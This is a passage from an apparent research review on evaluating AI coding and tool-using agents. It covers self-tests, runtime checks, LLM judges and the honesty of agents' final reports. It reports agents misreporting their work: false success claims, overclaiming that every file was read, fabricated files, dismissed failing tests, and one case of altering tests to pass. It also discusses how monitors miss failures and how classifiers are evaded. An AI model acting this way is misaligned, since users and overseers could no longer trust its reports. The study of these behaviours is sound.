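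The harness contributed to the untested revisions. Fourteen of the 15 came from SimpleAgent, which accepts a submission if the agent's latest execution ended without an error, even if that execution ran a different version of the program from the one submitted. A harness could prevent this by rerunning the tests on the submitted version.

### Whether the tests separate right code from wrong

A useful test passes on correct code and fails on wrong code, so an evaluator can score a test by running it on both. Hamdi and colleagues did this in a separate experiment in which 15 models wrote tests without running them. A test counted as successful only if it passed on the reference program and failed on the faulty programs chosen for it. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra had the highest test success rate, at 82.6%. An evaluator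 therefore can't assume a model that writes good programs also writes good tests.

In *SWE-Mutation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 800 software issues from real projects. They ran each model's test suite on the original bug, on the developers' fix, and on mutants, which are copies of the fix with a deliberate error added. DeepSeek-V3.1's tests failed on the bug and passed on the fix for only 10.20% of issues, and they rejected 36.15% of the mutants.

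On average, the test suites detected 71.04% of mutants made by conventional methods but only 39.81% of those a language model had designed to resemble common mistakes. However, Sun and colleagues favoured mutants that had already evaded several model-written test suites, which explains some of the drop. Readers also need the first measure to interpret the detection rate, because a suite that rejected every program would detect every mutant. The models date from 2025 and were testing code they had not written.

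*REAgent* (2026) reports a similar figure for tests that models write directly from an issue. Only 12.97% of these tests reproduced the bug and passed on the correct fix. A more structured method raised this to between 23% and 46%. The results suggest that imperfect tests can still help an agent solve more issues.

Coverage and mutation score are two common substitutes for this kind of scoring. Coverage is the share of the code that the tests run, and mutation score is the share of deliberately altered programs that they reject. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) found that these measures can be informative when the existing code is reasonably free of bugs and the aim is to catch errors in later changes. An agent that has just written the code can't assume it is reasonably free of bugs. Tests that run every line of the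 refund function and reject any change to its mistaken 30-day limit could score very well on both measures.

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied whether writing tests is associated with solving more issues, using 5,000 runs on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for only 2.4% of issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because these are different models, the comparison is weak evidence of what effect the tests had.

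Chen and colleagues made a better comparison by changing the prompt. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write test files, it began doing so on 93.2% of issues but solved the same number, 359 of 500. When they asked Kimi K2 Thinking not to write them, it solved 13 fewer issues. Across four models, the number of solved issues changed by 0 to 13, and none of the changes was statistically significant. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so a meaningful loss is possible. Under either prompt, agents could run existing tests or try short pieces of code, so the experiment measures the value of writing new test files, not of testing in general.

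Many of these files were only partly tests. On issues that Claude Opus 4.5 solved, its files contained an average of about 20 print statements and five assertions. A printed value shows what a program does, but the agent has to judge whether the value is right. An agent that had misread the refund policy would print `False` for day 34 and see nothing wrong.

### Errors that survive into later work

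Most coding benchmarks end after one request, so an error the agent missed has no further effect. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in stages. In one task, the agent first added a function that starts a run, then one that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and then support for file input. Hidden tests graded each stage, but the agent didn't see the results and built the next stage on the code it had produced.

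Agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, they did not notice the earlier error. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. LLM judges labelled whether the agent had noticed, and a human who independently labelled 60 of these stages agreed with them on 56.

The agents' own tests did little to reveal failures. Nearly three quarters of stages ended with a passing self-test, but those stages did only slightly better on the hidden tests for new behaviour than stages in general.

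| Previous stage | All stages that passed the hidden tests | Stages ending on a passing self-test that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |
| All stages, including first ones | 50.4% | 52.7% |

A passing self-test was a weak signal whether the previous stage had failed or succeeded. It added about two percentage points to the chance that the work was right after a failed stage, and about one after a successful stage. Wang and colleagues describe self-tests as least reliable after a failed stage, where only 24.5% of passes were right, but that figure is low mainly because most work built on a failed stage is wrong.

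Overall, a pass on the final test multiplied the odds that the work was right by about 1.1, compared with 2.3 for the first round of checks on terminal tasks. Timing may explain part of the gap. By the last test, an agent has usually fixed whatever its tests could expose, so most remaining errors are ones the tests can't detect. Testing may still have helped while the agent worked, but a final pass should add very little to a user's confidence in the result.

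Checking more of the acceptance criteria helped only somewhat. When the agent's checks exercised every criterion, 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% when they exercised only some. In 239 stages, the hidden tests failed even though the checks covered every criterion and passed, and the previous stage had no failure. Most of these failures came from wrong logic or a misread specification. One researcher examined 60 such stages to see whether the hidden tests were fair. The first requirement the agent failed was explicit in a specification in 34 cases, followed from the specifications in 12 and followed from the existing code in 14.

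Agents also tended to disregard failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing self-test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those cases, so it usually made this claim without checking. Some of the unchecked explanations were probably correct, because 45.2% of the stages that ended on a failing self-test passed the hidden tests.

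*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found the same weak relationship in longer sequences. Ten agents worked through 280 chains of 20 requests. Each request started a fresh conversation but used the code left by the previous one. The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests for their request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

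Agents sometimes submit work without acting on failures that their own tests reported. Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 wrong solutions that agents running on five models had submitted as complete. In at least 43, a test that failed in the hidden grading had also appeared in the agent's own test output, where its last mention still reported a failure. The true number is probably higher, because agents often print only a summary and the records keep at most 50 failing tests per request.

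An agent can correctly find that a test failure predates its change and still make the wrong decision. In one chain, Claude Fable 5 had to add a function for writing lists to a file. Two of the project's tests failed because they expected a colon that an earlier request had told the agent to leave out. The agent ran the tests on the starting code and correctly found that they had failed before its change. It then added the colon to make them pass, which broke the earlier work, and reported "All 87 tests pass". The benchmark contributed to this error because it had updated those two tests only in its hidden copy.

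Agents could often repair their mistakes once alerted to them. When five models received an outside message that verification had failed, with no other detail, they repaired between 29% and 45% of the wrong submissions in one attempt. Starting again on the same code without that message did not help.

### Checks that run after the agent has left

A test runs while the agent is still working. A runtime check is code in the finished program that checks for problems as the program runs and can raise an alarm. If the program runs unattended, a failure that raises no alarm continues until someone happens to notice it.

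*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) studied such checks in five domains. Three were games: the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, and the survival game Craftax. In the fourth domain, a program added and removed instances of a simulated online service as conditions changed. In the fifth, AppWorld, a program compiled a daily report from several apps. OpenAI's agent Codex wrote the programs for the main results, and parts of the study were repeated with six other models.

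Each agent improved its program over several rounds of feedback until it scored well. Its instructions were to write down the assumptions behind its rules, such as what an action achieves, and to check each one at every step. Cao and colleagues then froze the program and changed its environment in ways the agent had not seen during development. People or models with no access to the programs or their results wrote all but nine of the changes. The researchers kept a change only if the task remained possible.

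They ran each program for ten episodes under each change. Write *J*₀ for its average score in the original environment and *J*₁ for its average score after the change. The program failed if it lost more than half of its original performance:

J₁ < ½ J₀

Codex's Seaquest programs averaged 1.9 rescues per episode, so a typical program counted as failing if its average fell below half that, or 0.95. A check missed a failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than five of the ten episodes. Its miss rate is the share of all failures that it missed.

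Cao and colleagues compared the programs' own checks with two outside detectors, an outcome rule and a general monitor. The outcome rule raises an alarm when an episode has fewer than half the program's average number of successes. The general monitor learns the normal ranges of many recorded values from 20 ordinary episodes and raises an alarm when a run leaves those ranges. The last three columns show how often each one raised an alarm after a change the program had coped with.

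| Domain (failures) | Own checks: missed | Outcome rule: missed | Monitor: missed | Own checks: needless | Outcome rule: needless | Monitor: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (168) | 52% | 7% | 5% | 23% | 11% | 69% |
| Kangaroo (22) | 55% | 9% | 18% | 8% | 0% | 58% |
| Online service (25) | 64% | 8% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld (28) | 89% | n/a | 61% | 0% | n/a | 40% |
| Craftax (8) | 0% | 25% | 0% | 32% | 7% | 100% |

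The programs' own checks missed more than half of the failures in every domain except Craftax, where they caught all eight but also raised an alarm after 32% of the harmless changes. Eight failures from three programs are too few to show that Craftax is different.

The outcome rule did well partly because it nearly matches the definition of failure. Its results show that the programs could have detected most of these failures by counting their own successes, which makes the misses harder to excuse. This check isn't possible in AppWorld, where a program can't observe whether its report is correct.

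The general monitor had the advantage of records of normal runs, which the programs' own checks lacked. In Seaquest, Kangaroo and the online service, it raised alarms in at most 3% of episodes when the environment was unchanged, but it reacted to most harmless changes as well as harmful ones. In Craftax it was useless, raising alarms on 68% of unchanged days.

The miss rates are uncertain because many failures came from the same few programs and changes. The 95% interval runs from 32% to 71% for Seaquest and from 13% to 91% for Kangaroo. AppWorld's interval, 64% to 100%, is the only one entirely above 50%.

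Before collecting the AppWorld data, Cao and colleagues fixed two definitions of failure, but these produced too few failures to study. After seeing those results, they adopted a third, under which a day fails unless the whole report is correct. They then registered this definition in advance for a replication with 16 new Codex programs, whose checks missed 95% of failures. The replication is therefore better evidence than the original figure of 89%. But it used the same 12 changes, so it doesn't show how the checks would perform under others.

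### Why the checks stayed silent

One Seaquest program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one whenever it reached a diver. After a change made divers swim away from the submarine, the program never reached another diver. The check then had nothing to test, so the program raised no alarm as its rescues fell to zero.

The number of times a check applies can therefore be evidence too. Cao and colleagues counted how often each check was confirmed or contradicted and compared those counts with the counts from 20 normal episodes. This lowered the Seaquest miss rate from 52% to 15%. They chose this rule after looking at the Seaquest data, but it also worked fairly well on Codex programs in Kangaroo and the online service, where it missed 18% and 20% of failures. It still missed 48% of failures in online service programs written by the other models.

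Codex could usually repair the failures that its checks had missed. When the researchers called it back without saying what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 of these failures in Seaquest, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in AppWorld. Two weaker models, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, mostly failed to repair their service programs, so better checks would have helped them little.

For Codex, better failure detection raised scores far more than better repair did. In replayed ten-day deployments of failing Seaquest programs, the total score without any repair was 35% of what it would have been without the change. Repair triggered by the program's own checks raised this to 46%, and repair triggered by the general monitor raised it to 81%. Perfect repair triggered by the program's own checks would have added only one percentage point to the 46%.

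### Telling the agent what its checks are for

Outside AppWorld, the standard instructions did not mention that the program would run alone or that an alarm would call the agent back. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that only a failed check would call the agent back, and had the agents write new programs for Seaquest and AppWorld.

| Author and domain | Missed with standard instructions | Missed when told the purpose |
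|---|---|---|
| Codex, Seaquest | 69% | 6% |
| Codex, AppWorld | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AppWorld | 94% | 84% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5, AppWorld | 51% | 87% |
| gemma-4-31B, AppWorld | 86% | 100% |

All 16 new Codex programs for Seaquest checked that rescues kept happening within a certain time, which none of the standard programs did. Without this check, the new programs would have missed 70% of failures. In AppWorld, where there was no visible outcome, Codex compared the answers from independent calls to the apps.

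Constant alarms don't explain the improvement. In Seaquest, needless alarms after harmless changes rose only from 11% to 12%, although the new checks raised an alarm in 10% of unchanged episodes. In AppWorld, needless alarms after harmless changes rose from 0% to 9%, with none on unchanged days. By contrast, when the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest, its monitors missed nothing, but they raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged episodes.

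Codex could write good checks, but the standard instructions didn't lead it to do so. It followed them fairly literally, checking how the game worked but not whether it was still succeeding. An evaluator who used only those instructions would have badly underestimated its ability, while one who used only the new paragraph would have overestimated what it does by default. Testing both would show how its ability differs from its default behavior. A developer could also include the new paragraph in ordinary use, unlike a hint that a particular run contains an error.

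The open models' results are harder to interpret. These models may be unable to design such checks, or they may need more specific instructions. Mistral's apparent decline is misleading because half of its standard programs raised an alarm every day and so caught failures by accident. An evaluator who counted only missed failures would have preferred those programs to the new ones.

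## Comparing the agent's final report with the record

Users rarely see an agent's tests or the alarms its programs raise. They usually decide whether to trust the work by reading the agent's final report. If the agent discloses there that it skipped a check, the user can still run it, but the user has no reason to do so if the agent falsely reports that it ran the check.

### Testing a report claim by claim

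Suppose the online shop asks an agent to change the return period for faulty goods from 30 days to 180 wherever it appears. The agent finishes with this report, in which the "staging site" is a private copy of the shop's website for trying out changes:

> I changed the limit to 180 days in refunds.py and on the help page. I read all 12 email templates, and none of them mentions the old limit. All 31 tests pass. I also confirmed the new limit on the staging site.

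An evaluator can test the report in four steps:

1. Split it into claims about single actions or results, leaving out plans and opinions.
2. For each claim, write down the tool call and result that the trajectory would contain if the claim were true.
3. Look for them. The claim is supported if both are there. It is contradicted if the trajectory shows something else, or if a complete trajectory has no such call.
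4. Go through the trajectory for failures, skipped steps and late changes that the user would need to know about, such as a failing test that the agent dismissed. Any that the report leaves out are undisclosed.

| Claim | What the trajectory holds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the limit in refunds.py | A successful edit | Supported |
| Changed the limit on the help page | A successful edit | Supported |
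| Read all 12 email templates | Calls that opened nine of them | Contradicted |
| All 31 tests pass | A run with 31 passes, then another edit to refunds.py | Supported, but the later edit is undisclosed |
| Confirmed the new limit on the staging site | No call to the site | Contradicted |
| None | A failed attempt to edit the French help page | Undisclosed |

The agent never checked the staging site. If the new limit works there anyway, only the trajectory shows that the agent skipped the check. The trajectory can still support a false claim. For example, if the editing tool had returned "OK" without saving the help page, the trajectory would suggest that the page was saved.

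The method needs a complete trajectory. A missing call proves little if the harness deletes old steps or stores the work of subagents (agents that the main agent starts to do part of the job) somewhere else. The evaluator also has to interpret the claims correctly, which Maxwell's receipt checker failed to do. Words such as "reviewed" and "cross-checked" are particularly hard to interpret, since they could mean that the agent read a file or only that it searched the file for a phrase.

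The results also depend on whether the evaluator counts individual false claims or reports that contain at least one. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, a report with 20 claims has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of containing at least one false claim, compared with 8% for a report with four. A model that writes longer reports would therefore look less honest when the evaluator counts reports, even if its individual claims were just as reliable.

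### Claims to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by testing one kind of claim, that the agent had reviewed every file in a task. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks with planted defects.

| Task | Files | Defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full payment-card numbers |
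| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm whose response is switched off |
| Release check for a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request that checks authorization only for the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | An incorrect proof step |
| Sprint planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A backup job that reports success while failing |

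Every task was feasible. Even the largest used only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the eight proprietary models. Each agent had to write a one-page brief and explain how it had scoped its review. The prompts did not pressure it to exaggerate.

The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' command-line tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

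A program counted a file as touched if a tool result had shown the agent, or one of its subagents, at least one line that appears in no other file. The rule is lenient, because one line of a long file is enough. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the agent's final message, its saved brief, and the lists of touched and untouched files, but not the trajectory. It labelled each incomplete review as an admission if the agent disclosed the gap, an overclaim if the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, and an omission if the agent did neither. Smyth and colleagues call omissions and overclaims "misleading".

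Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%), and 80.4% of those runs were misleading. The table shows six of the 12 models. The first four numeric columns are shares of all runs.

| Model | All files touched | Admission | Omission | Overclaim | Misleading, among incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
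| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |
| All 12 models | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% | 80.4% |

Some overclaims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 gave an honest report in another run. It opened 87 proofs, reported that it had read 74 line by line, and described the unread ones as the main gap in its account.

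The 80.4% figure includes omissions, which need not contain a false statement, so the overclaim rate, 52.8% of incomplete runs, is closer to a rate of false claims. Some omissions are still quite misleading. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136. Other omissions may be fairly harmless, since a brief that fails to mention one unread file out of 519 would get the same label. An evaluator who ignored omissions would probably rank Grok-4.6 as the most honest model because it overclaimed in only 8 of its 100 runs, even though it left a gap unmentioned in 54 others.

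The overclaim rate is probably too low because the rule for touched files is lenient. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs but read 57% of their lines. It reported that it had read all 240, and this counted as complete coverage. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

Smyth and colleagues tested the judge's consistency by having it grade every incomplete run eight times. It gave the same label each time in 91.1% of cases, and most of the disagreements were between omission and overclaim. The judge could still be consistently wrong, so a comparison with human labels would be better evidence that it is accurate.

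### What the false reports concealed

Before the runs, Smyth and colleagues recorded which lines an agent would need to read to find each defect. A second judge decided whether the agent had reported the defect.

| Kind of report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| All files touched | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Omission | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Overclaim | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admission | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

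Overclaiming runs missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. This doesn't mean that overclaiming makes an agent worse at finding defects. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were generally harder to detect. Most of the pattern is explained by whether agents had read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all of those lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. Unlike an overclaim, an admission shows the user where to look next.

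An agent can also read a file without checking it. In a smaller test, Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single faulty proof. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in a corrected form without mentioning the change. It also claimed to have checked the argument line by line and found a justification for every step, although the faulty step had none. A tool log would support an agent's claim that it read a file, but an evaluator needs something like a planted defect to test whether the agent checked it.

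Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to all agent tasks. They used only five tasks, which they developed mainly by testing Claude Opus. They made the tasks large and scattered the evidence because simpler tasks did not reliably produce overclaims. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. To make recognition less likely, the researchers did not question the agents afterwards, so these runs can't show whether an agent would have recognised its own report as misleading.

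### Requiring subagents

Dividing the reading among subagents is one possible remedy. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times on the same tasks, requiring subagents in half the runs and prohibiting them in the rest.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, average per run | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, average per run | 67.0% | 87.3% |
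| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading, among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading, among all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty. The last row, calculated from their counts, is more favourable to subagents, because users would have received a misleading report about a third less often. The two rates differ because subagents turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones. The reviews that remained incomplete may have had smaller gaps, which an agent could more easily overlook or think not worth mentioning. The improvement came entirely from doing more of the work, as the number of reports that admitted a gap fell from 66 to 12.

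Delegation also creates a new way for a false claim to reach the user. If a subagent falsely tells the main agent that it read everything, the main agent may repeat the claim without knowing it is false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, as quoted by Smyth and colleagues, acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". An evaluator with the subagents' trajectories can find where such a claim began.

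### False success in customer service

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents' claims about results. The main data were 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the final state determines whether the agent succeeded. Advani classified each of the 1,730 failed runs as a false success if the agent's last message contained phrases such as "has been" or "successfully", as an honest failure if it contained phrases such as "I cannot", and as ambiguous if it contained both kinds of phrase or neither.

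| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to conclude that an action should have worked, even though it could have checked.

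Human labels for 200 of the runs agreed with the wording rule in 91.5% of cases, although the sample excluded ambiguous runs. More fundamentally, the rule can't identify which claim was false. If an agent refunds $30 instead of $40 and truthfully reports that "a refund of $30 has been processed", the run counts as a false success. Checking each claim separately would show that the report was accurate but the solution was wrong.

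Advani did not have to interpret messages on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, because some agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Of 1,879 failed runs, 75.8% were false successes, but those runs came from selected setups of older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they never write "fail", along with runs that ended with no status, of which the other two designs had 1,042. If all 1,042 failed, false successes would make up about 49% of failures in those two designs.

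### Why judges could not find the false successes

Advani then tested whether LLM judges could distinguish false successes from true ones. Each judge stated whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was, which gave every run a suspicion score. The measure of performance was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If *s*₁ is the score of a randomly chosen false success and *s*₀ the score of a randomly chosen true one, then

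AUROC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

A judge that guesses gets 0.5, and one that always ranks false successes above true ones gets 1.

Advani tried five judge models with five prompts each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.640, with the agent's last message removed. The same judge reached 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions.

Advani attributes the judges' poor performance to mistaking confident wording for evidence of completion. On average, they gave runs with honest-failure wording a suspicion score 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs with confident wording. But an agent's admission that it failed is real evidence of failure, so a good judge would show some gap too. The judges also did poorly when all of the agent's messages were removed, with AUROCs from 0.479 to 0.605. Wording is only part of the explanation, and the judges presumably also struggled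 to work out the final state from a long series of tool calls.

Advani reports a similar failure on AppWorld, where no judge scored above 0.54. This is much weaker evidence, because the judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task, and the test compared false successes with honest failures. The agent had failed in both cases, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

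### What word-based classifiers learned

Simple classifiers did better. Advani trained them on the frequencies of words and word pairs in tau2-bench runs. On tasks absent from the training data, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.85 and decision trees reached 0.83. A fine-tuned neural network did no better. The classifiers are also about 3,300 times faster than a judge.

However, they learn which words tend to accompany false claims and don't check whether anything happened. Some of those words may only reveal the subject of the task. Telecom accounted for only 15 of the 616 false successes (about 2%), but 44% of the successful runs. A rule that flagged every airline and retail run and no telecom run would therefore score 0.71 on the whole collection without examining the agent's behaviour.

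This may be why the classifiers transferred poorly. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the average AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised logistic regression's AUROC to 0.83, but the decision trees got worse. A change in how agents write could also cause the classifiers to miss false successes. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last messages of 50 honest failures so that they claimed success. All 50 now met the definition of a false success, but the decision-tree classifier flagged only ten.

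The study also overstates how much the classifiers would help human reviewers. It reports that reviewing the most suspicious 10% of runs would find 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. The precision figures imply that these two tests used very different mixtures of runs, because

share of false successes in the data = precision × share flagged / share found

By this calculation, false successes make up 7% of runs for the classifier (0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72) and 45% for the judge (0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13). When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge can find only 22% of them by flagging 10% of the runs. AUROC is the fairer comparison because it does not depend on this share, and the classifiers' AUROC is still clearly higher.

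### Whether a second party explains the 3%

Both the agent and the simulated customer can inspect the state in telecom tasks, but only the agent can in airline and retail tasks. Advani suggests this could be why false success is so rare in telecom, since a customer who can see that the problem remains can object before the agent closes the case.

Chance can't explain the gap, because 15 false successes among 442 failures gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 6%. The gap also appears when all runs are counted, with false successes making up roughly 10% of airline and retail runs but 0.4% of telecom runs.

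But telecom is the only domain with this arrangement, and its tasks differ in other ways. For example, Advani's wording rule counts a transfer to a human as an honest failure, so if telecom agents hand over unsolved cases more often, their false success rate would be low even if customers checked nothing. Advani reasonably treats the explanation as a hypothesis. To test it, a researcher could give simulated retail customers access to the order database in half of the runs and keep everything else the same.

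### Reports on impossible tasks

An evaluator can skip much of the work of establishing what happened by setting impossible tasks, because any claim of success is then false. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 such tasks in five groups, with GPT-5 as the judge.

| Obstacle | What the agent failed to disclose | Average | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
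| The tool for reading the file is broken | That it could not read the file | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the information | That the file was no help | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | That it used the similar file | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| There is no download tool | That the download failed | 72.1% | 72.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | That the download failed | 60.7% | 0.0% |

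When the file did not exist, agents wrote a fake version and saved it under the requested name in 45% of tasks, without any hint that it was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but it labelled them as synthetic, so they did not count. An evaluator needs several kinds of obstacle, because a test with only nonexistent files would have suggested that GPT-5 always reports a failed download (compare its scores in the last two rows).

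The instructions strongly affected how often agents hid failures. Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice between options, which can leave an agent with no permitted way to say that it failed. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the share of hidden failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Telling the models not to guess and to report any problems lowered the share by 33 to 48 points, but it remained between 25% and 50%. *DecepEval* (2026) found more deception in all three of its tasks when the instructions pushed agents to report success.

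### Stopping too early

Agents also leave work unfinished when nothing prevents them from completing it. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long cases in which they act as advocates for patients. Of the 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open. Only 219 runs reached the action limit.

Two reviewers labelled the final summaries. Of the 717 that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome. Users need this figure because they see the claim and want to know how likely it is to be false. Advani's percentages are shares of failed runs, which users can't identify. On tau2-bench, 36% of failures were false successes, but if every successful run also claimed success, only 7% of the completion claims were false.

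Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, studied early stopping in search agents. They selected 215 questions whose answers must meet at least three independent conditions. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, kept a ledger of each run. For every candidate answer and condition, it recorded whether the search results had confirmed the condition, refuted it or left it open, and whether the agent had affirmed it, denied it or not addressed it. They called an answer "underverified" if the results did not confirm every condition. In a human evaluation, these verdicts were 93% accurate.

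The most accurate agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, but 52.1% of its answers were underverified. For 19% of the questions, it answered correctly without confirming every condition. A test that scored only final answers would have given it full credit for those.

Ko and colleagues found four patterns, in which agents affirmed a condition without evidence, overlooked evidence against it, repeated searches that turned up nothing new, or stopped without addressing it. The first is the closest to an overclaim. The other patterns don't require a false statement, since an agent can give an answer without claiming to have verified it, and it may know some facts without searching. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a related result from the benchmark SeekBench, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

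Ko and colleagues also showed agents the evidence part of the ledger as they worked. For an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, this cut underverified answers from 76.3% to 49.8% and raised accuracy from 39.1% to 50.7%. Making the same agent search for longer cut underverified answers nearly as much, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy only to 41.3%. The gain in accuracy is more convincing than the drop in underverified answers, because gpt-oss-120b kept both the ledger shown to the agent and the one used to score it. For Tongyi DeepResearch, which received a ledger from a smaller model, the rate of underverified answers barely changed (52.1% to 51.4%).

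### How developers measure false completion claims

AI developers also measure false completion claims in their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a score for such claims, according to Smyth and colleagues. Digital Applied (2026) describes a related test from the card, in which models summarised a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5.

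That is a large improvement, but Fable 5 overclaimed in 39% of its runs on OverclaimBench. The results are compatible because the two evaluations measure different things. When a test fails, the error message is in the model's context, and an honest summary only has to repeat it. No such message appears when the agent skips a file, so it has to compare what it read with what the task required. A low score on Anthropic's evaluation is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice and disclose that it skipped work.

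A newer model can be less honest in some respects. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often followed instructions in system prompts to assert things it knew to be false. This differs from spontaneous overclaiming, but it could matter if a company's instructions discourage its agent from admitting problems.

Comparisons between models also depend on whether the models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic said little about how this changed the model's behaviour. If models report more honestly when they suspect a test, some of the improvement in their scores may not carry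 over to ordinary use.

GPT-5 did much better than o3 on OpenAI's honesty tests, which used broken tools and blocked coding tasks. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also covers coding traffic and lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours there. Traffic and specially built tests contain different tasks, so comparing results from one with results from the other can't show whether a model has improved.

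On OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models overclaimed in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 93.6%, even though OpenAI had introduced training that rewards models for admitting failure. The training may still have helped, since nobody has tested the same models without it. But it used impossible tasks, and its benefits may not extend to tasks that are possible but tedious.

Agents probably overclaim much less often in ordinary use than on OverclaimBench, whose tasks Smyth and colleagues designed to demand thorough review. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. That figure covers only severe cases, so it may leave out many smaller overclaims, such as when an agent says it read a file that it never opened.

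## Who checks, when, and with what evidence

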